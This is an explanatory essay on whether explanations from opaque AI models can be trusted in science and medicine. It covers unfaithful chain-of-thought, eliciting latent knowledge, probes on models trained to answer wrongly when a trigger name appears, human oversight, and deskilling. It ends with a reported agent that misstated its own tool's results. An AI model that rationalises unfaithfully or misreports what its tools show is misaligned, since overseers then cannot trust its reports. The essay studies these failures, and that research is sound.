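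Planted hints are artificial, but Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for mismatches in ordinary questions the same year. They asked models whether X was larger than Y and, separately, whether Y was larger than X. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument for each answer. These contradictions were systematic for 13% of question pairs with GPT-4o mini, but for only 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The method detects only rationalisations that lead to a contradiction, so a low rate doesn't show that the remaining explanations are faithful.

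A model's stated reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to reach the answer. In 2025 the evaluator METR repeated the hint experiment with hints that took several steps of working to use. The models almost always wrote out the working, because they could not use the hints otherwise. A prediction from a patient's records may not need any written steps, in which case the explanation need not reflect the computation. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so an operator should repeat these tests on the model in use.

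The hint experiment is easy to adapt and doesn't require a domain theory. Suppose a model rates a patient as high-risk and gives her kidney results as the reason. The operator can change the kidney results and rerun the model, then restore them and change something the explanation didn't mention, such as the name of her hospital. If only the second change alters the rating, the explanation is unfaithful. BioReason shows why this test is useful. It was as accurate with shuffled DNA as with the real sequence, so a written reason that cited the DNA on those questions would probably not have described what made the answer correct.

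### When a model detects more than people can judge

One response to unfaithful reasons is to train the model to report what it has detected. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a basic difficulty with this, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal activity could reflect the theft even though the video looks normal, and the owner wants the AI to say truthfully whether the diamond is still there.

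The obvious approach is to train the model on questions whose answers people know. But two very different ways of answering would do equally well in training. The model could report what it has detected, or it could predict what a person would believe after seeing the evidence. A medical version shows where they differ:

| Case | Model has detected | Doctors would conclude | Answer if it reports what it detected | Answer if it predicts the doctors' belief |
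|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: clear tumour | Tumour | Tumour | Yes | Yes |
| Training: healthy patient | No tumour | No tumour | No | No |
| New: tumour too early to see | Tumour | No tumour | Yes | No |
| New: harmless mark that looks like a tumour | No tumour | Tumour | No | Yes |

Doctors can label only the cases they can judge, so the training cases can't show whether the model reports what it has learned or predicts what doctors believe. If some labels are wrong, training even favours predicting doctors' beliefs, because that matches the wrong labels too. The model would then fail in the cases where what it has learned would be most useful, and its answers would still seem sensible to doctors.

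Christiano and colleagues considered several remedies and found a way each might fail. Experts with better tools could label harder cases, but some cases might always be beyond them. Developers could favour the simpler of the two ways of answering, but translating the model's internal concepts into human ones might be more complicated than imitating a person, especially if the model represents the domain in unfamiliar terms. They could instead favour the faster way, but imitating human judgement might also be faster than translating.

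This worst-case argument shows that training on human judgements doesn't guarantee honest reports, but not that models usually learn to imitate people's beliefs. If a model has already detected a tumour, reporting it may be easier than predicting what a doctor would think. The disagreement is partly about how closely a model's internal concepts resemble ours. There is less reason to expect a close match in a poorly understood domain, because people may have no concept for what the model has detected.

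Some experiments suggest that probes can help. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They then trained probes on questions without the name and tested them on questions with it. The best probes recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful settings, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. The models evidently still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one. But the researchers had trained the models to make these errors and knew every correct answer.

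Another idea is to look for truth without any labels. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022 to search the activations for something that behaves as the truth should. If *p* is the probability that a probe assigns to a statement and *q* is the probability it assigns to the statement's negation, the probe should make this small:

$$\bigl(p-(1-q)\bigr)^2+\min(p,q)^2$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The method uses no human judgements, so people's mistakes can't directly distort its results. However, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that many properties other than truth satisfy the formula. When they added a character's opinion to each text, the method often found that opinion instead of the correct answer. What people would believe also satisfies the formula, so the method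 can't distinguish it from what the model has detected.

Waiting for outcomes avoids the problem for some questions. If doctors follow the patients for a few years, the early tumours will become visible, and developers can train and test the model on what happened instead of what doctors believed at the time. This doesn't help with questions that can't be answered by observing later events, such as why the tumour formed.

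## Deciding whether the model has found something true about the domain

Scientists in fields from neuroscience to economics now use explanation methods to learn about their subject and not just about the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that these explanations don't justify such conclusions about the subject, no matter how accurate the model or how faithful the explanation. Suppose a model predicts heart failure accurately, and an explanation correctly shows that it relies on a little-studied protein in the blood. On their view, it doesn't follow that the protein helps cause heart failure.

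### What accuracy and faithfulness leave out

Oh and Jin write *f* for the process in the world, *h* for the model and *g* for the explanation:

$$f \longleftarrow h \longleftarrow g$$

The arrows mean that the explanation approximates the model, which approximates the world. Their argument has five steps.

1. A reliable model's predictions match the outcomes. This can justify believing its next prediction, as reliabilists hold.
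2. A faithful explanation correctly reports what the model computes, which is a fact about the model.
3. A claim about causes or mechanisms needs a further premise, that the model reaches its predictions in the way the world produces the outcomes.
4. Neither check tests this premise. People check reliability by comparing predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model.
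5. Doing better on either check doesn't help, so support for the premise has to come from somewhere else.

The COVID-19 networks that used X-ray markers show the mildest form of the problem. An explanation that highlighted a marker correctly showed what the network used, but it didn't show whether the marker was a real sign of disease. Researchers could tell that it wasn't because they knew what radiologists look for and where the images came from.

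In that case, testing at new hospitals also exposed the fault, but such tests miss shortcuts that every hospital shares. If sick patients lie differently from healthy ones everywhere, a model that detects posture will score the same as one that detects the disease. Only a sick patient lying the way healthy patients do would distinguish the two models. Someone would have to create such a case by editing an image, or find a ward where staff position everyone identically. Either approach requires some knowledge of the disease or of how staff take the images.

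A model can predict every possible case correctly and still work differently from the world. For example, one model of a lone planet orbiting a star might fit an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continue the curve, while another calculates the star's pull and uses it to work out how the planet will move. Both models' predictions are always right, but a faithful explanation of the ellipse model would not include a force. A scientist who happened to have the force model would believe something true about gravity, but Oh and Jin call this luck because her evidence would be no better than that of a colleague with the ellipse model.

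Developers could avoid this by allowing only models that have the domain's real causal structure. Oh and Jin reply that the developers would then be assuming the structure, not learning it from the model. The assumption also leaves details open, since a model required to go from X-ray to lung damage to diagnosis could still detect lung damage in a way that has nothing to do with how the disease causes it.

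In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) are more optimistic. According to the no miracles argument, the best explanation of science's predictive success is that its theories are approximately true. The paper extends a version of this argument to systems such as AlphaFold2, taking their success as a sign that they accurately represent important aspects of the world. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, instead compares learned models to highly idealised toy models, which can be useful to science without resembling what they model.

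An accurate model could be more likely than an inaccurate one to share the domain's structure, even if accuracy doesn't prove that it does. How much more likely depends on how often accurate models share their domains' structure. That is hard to find out in a poorly understood domain, but researchers can test it in domains whose structure they already know.

### Possible and actual explanations

Oh and Jin distinguish two conclusions that scientists draw from explanations. The stronger conclusion is that the explanation shows how the domain actually works, for example that the protein causes heart failure. They argue that scientists can't draw this conclusion without outside evidence. The weaker conclusion is that the explanation shows only how the domain might work, which gives scientists a hypothesis to test.

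The weak reading also needs some outside support. A list of what a model uses will include accidents of the data, and the list doesn't show which items those are. An item counts as a serious hypothesis only if it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems, or can be tested.

The distinction comes from Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, which illustrates it with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, although a coin can be in the minority without moving. The model shows how personal preferences could produce segregation without institutional racism, but not that they did so in any real city. Researchers took many years to find even limited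 evidence that preferences were an actual cause.

Schelling's model is completely readable, but it did not explain real segregation because it lacked evidence connecting it to real cities. The network that inferred sexual orientation from faces had the same link uncertainty. Sullivan therefore thinks that evidence connecting a model to its subject improves our understanding of that subject more than looking inside the model does.

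Sullivan's medical example is Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from hospital records. It was more accurate than competing models on a wide range of conditions, including schizophrenia, but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having the test is weak evidence of illness. The network may therefore be tracking doctors' decisions to order tests as well as the diseases. Sullivan suggests reducing this uncertainty with clinical trials, studies that follow patients over time and further statistical models.

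Critics reply that a neural network is far more opaque than Schelling's model. Anyone can state Schelling's rule and reason about its effects without knowing how a computer carries it out, but nobody can do this for a large network. The critics seem right, and the difference matters most at the start of an investigation, because scientists can't look for evidence about a pattern until they know what the pattern is. Once they have identified it, they can't learn whether it is a real cause by studying the network further.

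Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, objects that Sullivan overstates how much learned models explain. Unlike Schelling's coins, these models learn from real data, so they already have an empirical connection to their subject. In her view, scientists instead lack knowledge of the causal mechanism behind the patterns the model has found. If she is right, confirming in more hospitals that the protein predicts heart failure would do little to explain the disease, and researchers would need to find out what the protein does.

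### Accurate orbits and the wrong law of gravity

Planetary motion is a good test of whether an accurate model works the way its domain does, because physicists know the law. In the orbit experiment mentioned earlier, from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed the planets would not move.

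Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues gave the transformer some examples of the correct forces and trained it further to predict the rest. They then used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions, and repeated the search on five random samples of solar systems.

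| Sample | Formula that best matched the transformer's forces |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

Three of the formulas don't include distance. The search method didn't cause this, because it recovered Newton's law from all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. The formulas show that the transformer's forces didn't follow any single law. They only roughly summarize its poor predictions, though, so they don't show that it contains five laws of gravity.

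The transformer might have failed because of something peculiar to forces, so Vafa and colleagues developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A model given only a few examples of a new task has to extrapolate from them, and how it extrapolates reveals which patterns it favours. The tester chooses a theory of the domain and identifies what counts as the state of the system under that theory. In the board game Othello, for instance, the state is the position of the pieces, and different sequences of moves can lead to the same position.

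The tester then creates many small tasks in which the answer depends only on the state. For Othello, each task randomly assigns 0 or 1 to every position. The tester trains a fresh copy of the model on each task and examines its answers *m̂* for new sequences *x* and *x′*. Two scores summarise the results:

$$\text{Same state: }\Pr\bigl(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x')\bigr)\qquad\text{Different states: }1-\Pr\bigl(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x')\bigr)$$

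A model that has learned the state should give the same answer to sequences that lead to the same position, and often different answers to sequences that lead to different positions. Vafa and colleagues used 100 tasks of 100 examples each and rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They also tested models of a simpler game, in which a piece moves along a line of five squares.

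| Model | Legal moves | Same state | Different states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line game, transformer | 100% | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Line game, LSTM (an older type of network) | 100% | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Othello, transformer | 99.9% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Othello, transformer with no training on games | Not applicable | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The Othello transformer almost always predicted legal moves, but its probe scores were no better than those of a copy that had not been trained on any games. It seems to have grouped positions by which moves were legal, since it was more likely to confuse two positions if they allowed the same moves. Such a grouping is enough to predict legal moves. A medical model could similarly learn only as much about a disease as is needed to predict the diagnosis.

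For planets, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the tasks use simple functions of these numbers. The orbit transformer also did poorly on these tasks, often making similar predictions for systems in very different states and different predictions for systems in nearly the same state.

A model can score low on the probe and still have learned something useful. Training on Othello games raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% at judging which colour had more pieces, although its probe scores didn't improve. Still, among the models trained on games, those with better probe scores tended to do better on new tasks about the board.

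### A network with a shorter memory

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the orbit transformer's failure to how its developers, Vafa and colleagues, had set it up. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting representation. Before training, the representations of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant bins. Even after training, the best linear estimate of a planet's position from these representations had an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents positions this poorly will have trouble calculating distances, and therefore forces.

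Liu and colleagues made three changes. They gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. During training, they added noise to the past positions, so that the network learned to cope with small errors in its own earlier predictions. Finally, they let it see only the two most recent positions. Over a short time step, Newton's laws need no more than that:

$$r_{t+1}\approx 2r_t-r_{t-1}+(\Delta t)^2a(r_t),\qquad a(r)=-GM\frac{r}{|r|^3}$$

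Here *r* is the planet's position relative to the star, *Δt* is the length of the step and *M* is the star's mass. 2*r*ₜ − *r*ₜ₋₁ is where the planet would go if it kept moving in a straight line at the same speed. The correction comes from *a*, the acceleration caused by the star's gravity. A network given only two positions therefore has to calculate something like the force to predict the next one, but with 100 positions it can fit an ellipse instead.

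Liu and colleagues used linear probes to find out which quantities the networks represented internally. The table gives the R² of the probes.

| Positions the network could see | Force | Size, shape and direction of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer memory predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between the networks by accuracy would have picked the one that represented ellipses better than forces. Its ellipses correctly describe the orbits but don't explain why planets follow them.

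This experiment only partly answers Vafa and colleagues. Probes show that a network contains information about force, but they don't show that it would apply Newton's law to a new task. The star's mass was also the same for every orbit, so the network didn't have to learn how force depends on it. Even so, the experiment shows that a transformer's failure to learn a law can come from its design.

Both teams relied on already knowing the law. Vafa and colleagues had to specify Newton's theory before they could test for it, which they acknowledge is a limitation. Liu and colleagues knew to look for forces, and limited their model's memory to two positions because Newton's equations need only two. Biologists studying an unfamiliar disease would not know which quantities to look for or how much of a patient's history matters. Limiting a medical model to the last two visits could hide the effect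 of a chemical the patient inhaled 30 years ago.

People who didn't know Newton's law could still have seen that the five formulas disagreed, as long as they could measure some forces for the transformer to learn from. An operator can run the same check by extracting a rule from each of several random parts of the data. If the rules conflict, none of them is likely to be a general law, but even rules that agree could all describe the same shortcut.

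### Evidence when nobody knows the law

Oh and Jin do not specify what counts as good corroboration. The standard probably varies between fields, but the evidence should at least distinguish the proposed mechanism from alternative explanations. In the heart failure example, the protein might damage the heart, or a damaged heart might release the protein, and the model's forecasts could be accurate in either case.

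An experiment on the domain is usually the best way to tell them apart. Researchers could lower the protein in animals, or in a trial with patients, and see whether fewer hearts fail. Lowering the protein's value in the model's input and running the model again can show that the model relies on the protein, but not that the protein affects the heart.

If lowering the protein doesn't help, the protein may still be a good warning sign. The operator could keep using the model for forecasts but should not treat people by lowering the protein. Even a positive result has limits, because an experiment may change the protein far more than any disease does, or have side effects that cause the improvement.

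When researchers can't run an experiment, they can sometimes find independent evidence. For example, some people might inherit a gene variant that keeps the protein low for life. If the protein causes heart failure, these people should develop heart failure less often than others, unless the variant also affects the heart in some other way.

Positive results from several tests are stronger evidence when the tests don't share the same errors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each test supports 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. If the tests' errors are independent, each positive result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 0.80/0.05, or 16.

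| True hypotheses before testing | True after one positive test | True after two independent positive tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 72% |

If the second test reuses the same flawed blood samples, it may add almost nothing. The table also shows a risk of extracting hundreds of features from a model and testing them all. When few of the features reflect real mechanisms, most of those that pass a single test will be false positives. In a poorly understood domain, researchers rarely know which row of the table applies to them, so they should be reluctant to stop testing after one success.

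New predictions are a third source of support, if they concern cases where the rival explanations disagree. Every orbit in the two teams' main experiments was an ellipse, so predicting another million of them would not have shown whether a model had learned gravity or only fitted curves. Real planets also pull on one another, which slightly distorts their orbits. In 1846, astronomers used Newton's law and irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet should be, and found Neptune close to that position.

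The protein hypothesis also makes a prediction of this kind. If the protein damages the heart, its level should rise before the heart weakens, rather than afterward, as it would if a damaged heart released the protein. Researchers should write down such a prediction before they look at the data, or they may choose whichever of many possible predictions turned out to be right. The fragment-length hypothesis from Pleiades has passed one small predictive test in new people, but that test could not show whether Alzheimer's disease causes the difference in fragment length.

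### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

People can test an idea from a model much faster in chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted patterns from AlphaZero's internals and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

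AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared the activations *z*⁺ along the continuation it preferred with the activations *z*⁻ along an inferior one. They then looked for a pattern *v*, using as few activations as possible, that was at least as strong at every step *t* of the preferred continuation:

$$\min_v\|v\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\ge v\cdot z_t^-\ \text{for every }t$$

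They called each such pattern a concept. When AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. The method doesn't require anyone to name a concept in advance, but it produces many useless ones, so they applied two filters.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to a weaker player, an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions involving the concept. Schut and colleagues trained this version on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, keeping those that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games.

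Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but without any description of the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

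Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness made it possible to sacrifice the queen later for long-term gain, which would otherwise have lost the game. After seeing the continuation, the grandmaster called the idea "clever".

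Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. It had only four participants and had no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. The grandmasters may have learned to look for surprising moves in general, although players at their level already do this. According to the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but then chose another, which counted as wrong, so the scores may understate what they learned.

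A more serious limitation is that an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so the scores measure agreement with the model rather than the quality of its ideas. This is a fairly small problem in chess, because AlphaZero's strength is well established and a grandmaster can play out a continuation and look for a better reply. Chess players also know all the rules, even if they don't know the best strategy.

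Doctors could not check a medical model's ideas this way. If they learned from a model that recognised hospital markers, they might agree with it more often while becoming worse at diagnosis. A hospital that copied the three-stage design should therefore grade its doctors against biopsies or later outcomes instead of the model's answers. It should also give another group of doctors the same amount of practice without the model's ideas, to find out whether the ideas caused any improvement.

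## Keeping people able to question the model

Many operators respond to doubts about an opaque model by having a person approve its predictions, and some laws now require this. It works only if the person can tell when to overrule the model. A reviewer who understands neither the model nor the domain may have no grounds for disagreeing with a prediction.

### What a reviewer has to add

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right in a share *a* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers, but also spoils a share *s* of its right ones by overruling them. The share of correct final answers is

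$$a(1-s)+(1-a)c$$

This is higher than *a* only if

$$\frac{c}{s}>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

If the model is right 90% of the time, a reviewer raises accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. A reviewer who corrects half of the errors but overrules 2% of the right answers brings accuracy to 93.2%. One who overrules 5% of answers at random lowers it to 86%, and one who approves everything adds delay without changing accuracy.

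A reviewer without a domain theory can still find some problems with a model. She may know a fact the model wasn't given, for example that the laboratory mixed up two patients' samples. She can also notice missing inputs, or object that the model predicts the wrong outcome for the decision at hand. But she can't judge whether an unfamiliar pattern is real.

### Clinicians shown a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a faulty model. They had 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, look at their X-rays, and judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

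The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% on two patients without AI help. They then saw six patients with AI predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations, which were heatmaps highlighting the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction. The table gives the change from 73.0% in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

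| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, accuracy was 2.3 points higher with explanations than without them, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment therefore doesn't show that explanations helped, although it can't rule out a moderate benefit.

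One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, and that some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. These clinicians could have rejected the explanation because they knew that pneumonia affects the lungs. An operator with no theory of the domain would have been even less likely to reject it.

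Later research has mostly found the same. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding SmoothGrad explanations brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

Wrong advice can mislead even experienced people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, far more often than with real systems, so the effect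 may be smaller in ordinary practice.

A missing alert can mislead people too. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, ten British screening readers working alone found a median of 71% of the cancers an AI had missed, but only 39% when they could see its prompts.

Teaching people about AI may not be enough to prevent this. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped.

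Training in the domain may protect people better. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation of breast imaging decisions, trainees with more radiology training had much lower odds of accepting wrong advice (odds ratio 0.09), though only 20 took part. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, cites evidence that people defer to a model more when its answer is hard to check. In a poorly understood domain, answers are usually hard to check, and operators can't rely on domain training to compensate.

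### When people and models do better together

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. This is consistent with the formula above, since people who are good at a task are probably also good at telling which of the AI's answers to reject.

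In one trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex cases. Their median score was 76% with the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians would have scored higher by copying its answers. *Enhancing physicians' radiology diagnostics of COVID-19's effects on lung health* found a smaller gap between physicians using an algorithm and the algorithm alone. The algorithm's error was 39.5% lower than the physicians', but physicians who used it reduced their error by only about 30%.

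Results have been better in breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0, and cut the reading workload by 44%. It caught a larger share of cancers (80.5% versus 73.8%) without raising more false alarms. Radiologists did better with AI than without it, but the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether the combination was also better than the AI by itself.

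Sánchez suggests that AI helps more in screening because a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a complex diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it is a reasonable guide for operators. A person and a model are most likely to do better together if the person has information or skill the model lacks, makes different mistakes, and can check the model's answers with little effort.

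The operator can find out whether a reviewer helps by measuring the accuracy of the reviewer alone, the model alone and the two together on the same cases. If the model alone does best, the reviewer may be more useful checking the inputs for errors than second-guessing every prediction.

### Whether people lose the skill to work alone

Reviewers who rely on a model may lose the ability to question it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the system was active on some days and off on others.

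*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 performed without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of colonoscopies in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

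After AI arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with it and 22.4% without it. The same doctors had found them in 28.4% before they ever used AI. A trial that began after AI arrived would therefore have shown it raising detection, without measuring the higher rate from before. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI for this reason.

The study was not randomised, and other things changed when the clinics introduced AI. Venet Osmani, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so heavier workloads may explain the drop. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, so the patients may also have differed. The detection rate fell most at the two clinics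 where it had been highest, which could partly be a return to normal after unusually good months. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so the rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

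| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. But for the experienced doctors, the 95% interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a decline. The less experienced doctors had gained about 17 months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a decline.

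The two studies may also have measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and may have got into the habit of waiting for it to mark something. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, so any such habit could have faded. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even linked early training with AI to better performance later, but it covered only six doctors.

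In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues respond to the Polish study by arguing that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may redirect their attention to other parts of the job. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills people need when the AI fails. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

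Colonoscopy clinics can at least measure this skill, because a laboratory can confirm whether a growth is an adenoma. In a domain where nobody can check a judgement, people could lose their skill without anyone noticing, and new staff might never acquire it.

### Intellectual debt

In *Intellectual Debt*, the legal scholar Zittrain describes a related loss that affects whole societies. People incur intellectual debt when they accept an answer that works without knowing why, as they often do with new drugs. They can clear the debt later by finding the explanation. Zittrain thinks such debt is often worth taking on, but he has three worries about how quickly machine learning adds to it.

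His first worry is that people can't predict how a system will handle unusual cases if they don't know how it works. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to people, but Google's image recogniser classified it as guacamole. There is strong evidence for this worry even when nobody is trying to fool a model. The weather networks trained without strong cyclones, for example, produced wrong forecasts for Hurricane Lee with no warning of the error.

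Zittrain also worries about debts that interact when automated systems respond to one another. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen found a used book about flies on sale for $1.7 million. One seller always charged 0.9983 times the price of a second seller, who always charged 1.27059 times the price of the first. Each round of updates therefore multiplied the price by

$$0.9983\times1.27059\approx1.268$$

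At that rate, a $100 book passes $1.7 million after 41 rounds. Each seller's rule was reasonable on its own. One wanted to be slightly cheaper, and the other probably didn't own the book and planned to buy it from the first. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms wiped more than $1 trillion from US share indices for 36 minutes. These cases show that interacting systems can fail even when each one works as intended. But the book sellers used simple formulas, so their case doesn't show how often opaque models will fail this way.

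Zittrain's third and deepest worry is that theorists will come to seem unnecessary. Companies hold much of the data and may be satisfied with answers alone, and funders who want answers may draw academics away from explaining them. He quotes a protein researcher who complained that his field gave far more prestige to large datasets than to new concepts. This is one scientist's impression, so the evidence is weaker than for Zittrain's other worries. Some researchers are also trying to find the missing explanations, as Goodfire did when it looked for the reason behind Pleiades' Alzheimer's predictions.

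Zittrain proposes a public "balance sheet" that records where people rely on unexplained answers, so that researchers know which answers most need explaining. An operator can keep a smaller one listing each decision that depends on a model, the evidence for relying on the model, and who would notice if it failed.

### An agent that contradicted its own tool

Opaque models now use one another's output directly. In biology, researchers use agents, which are language models that plan an analysis and run other software, including foundation models. Cai and colleagues describe an agent, built with a system called Paper2Agent, that could use AlphaGenome, a model that predicts gene activity from DNA. Researchers asked the agent which gene explained the effect of a DNA variant linked to cholesterol. It named SORT1 and cited AlphaGenome's score as evidence.

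The agent's stated reasoning contradicted both its tool and the experimental evidence. Experiments had already established that SORT1 was the right gene, but AlphaGenome had scored two other genes, CELSR2 and PSRC1, higher. The agent also reported that the variant reduced SORT1's activity, whereas experiments show an increase.

SORT1's role was already known, so the language model may have learned the answer from published papers, a possibility that someone who checked only the final answer would have missed. No such papers exist for a gene that nobody has investigated, so the agent's success with SORT1 is weak evidence of how it would do with such a gene.

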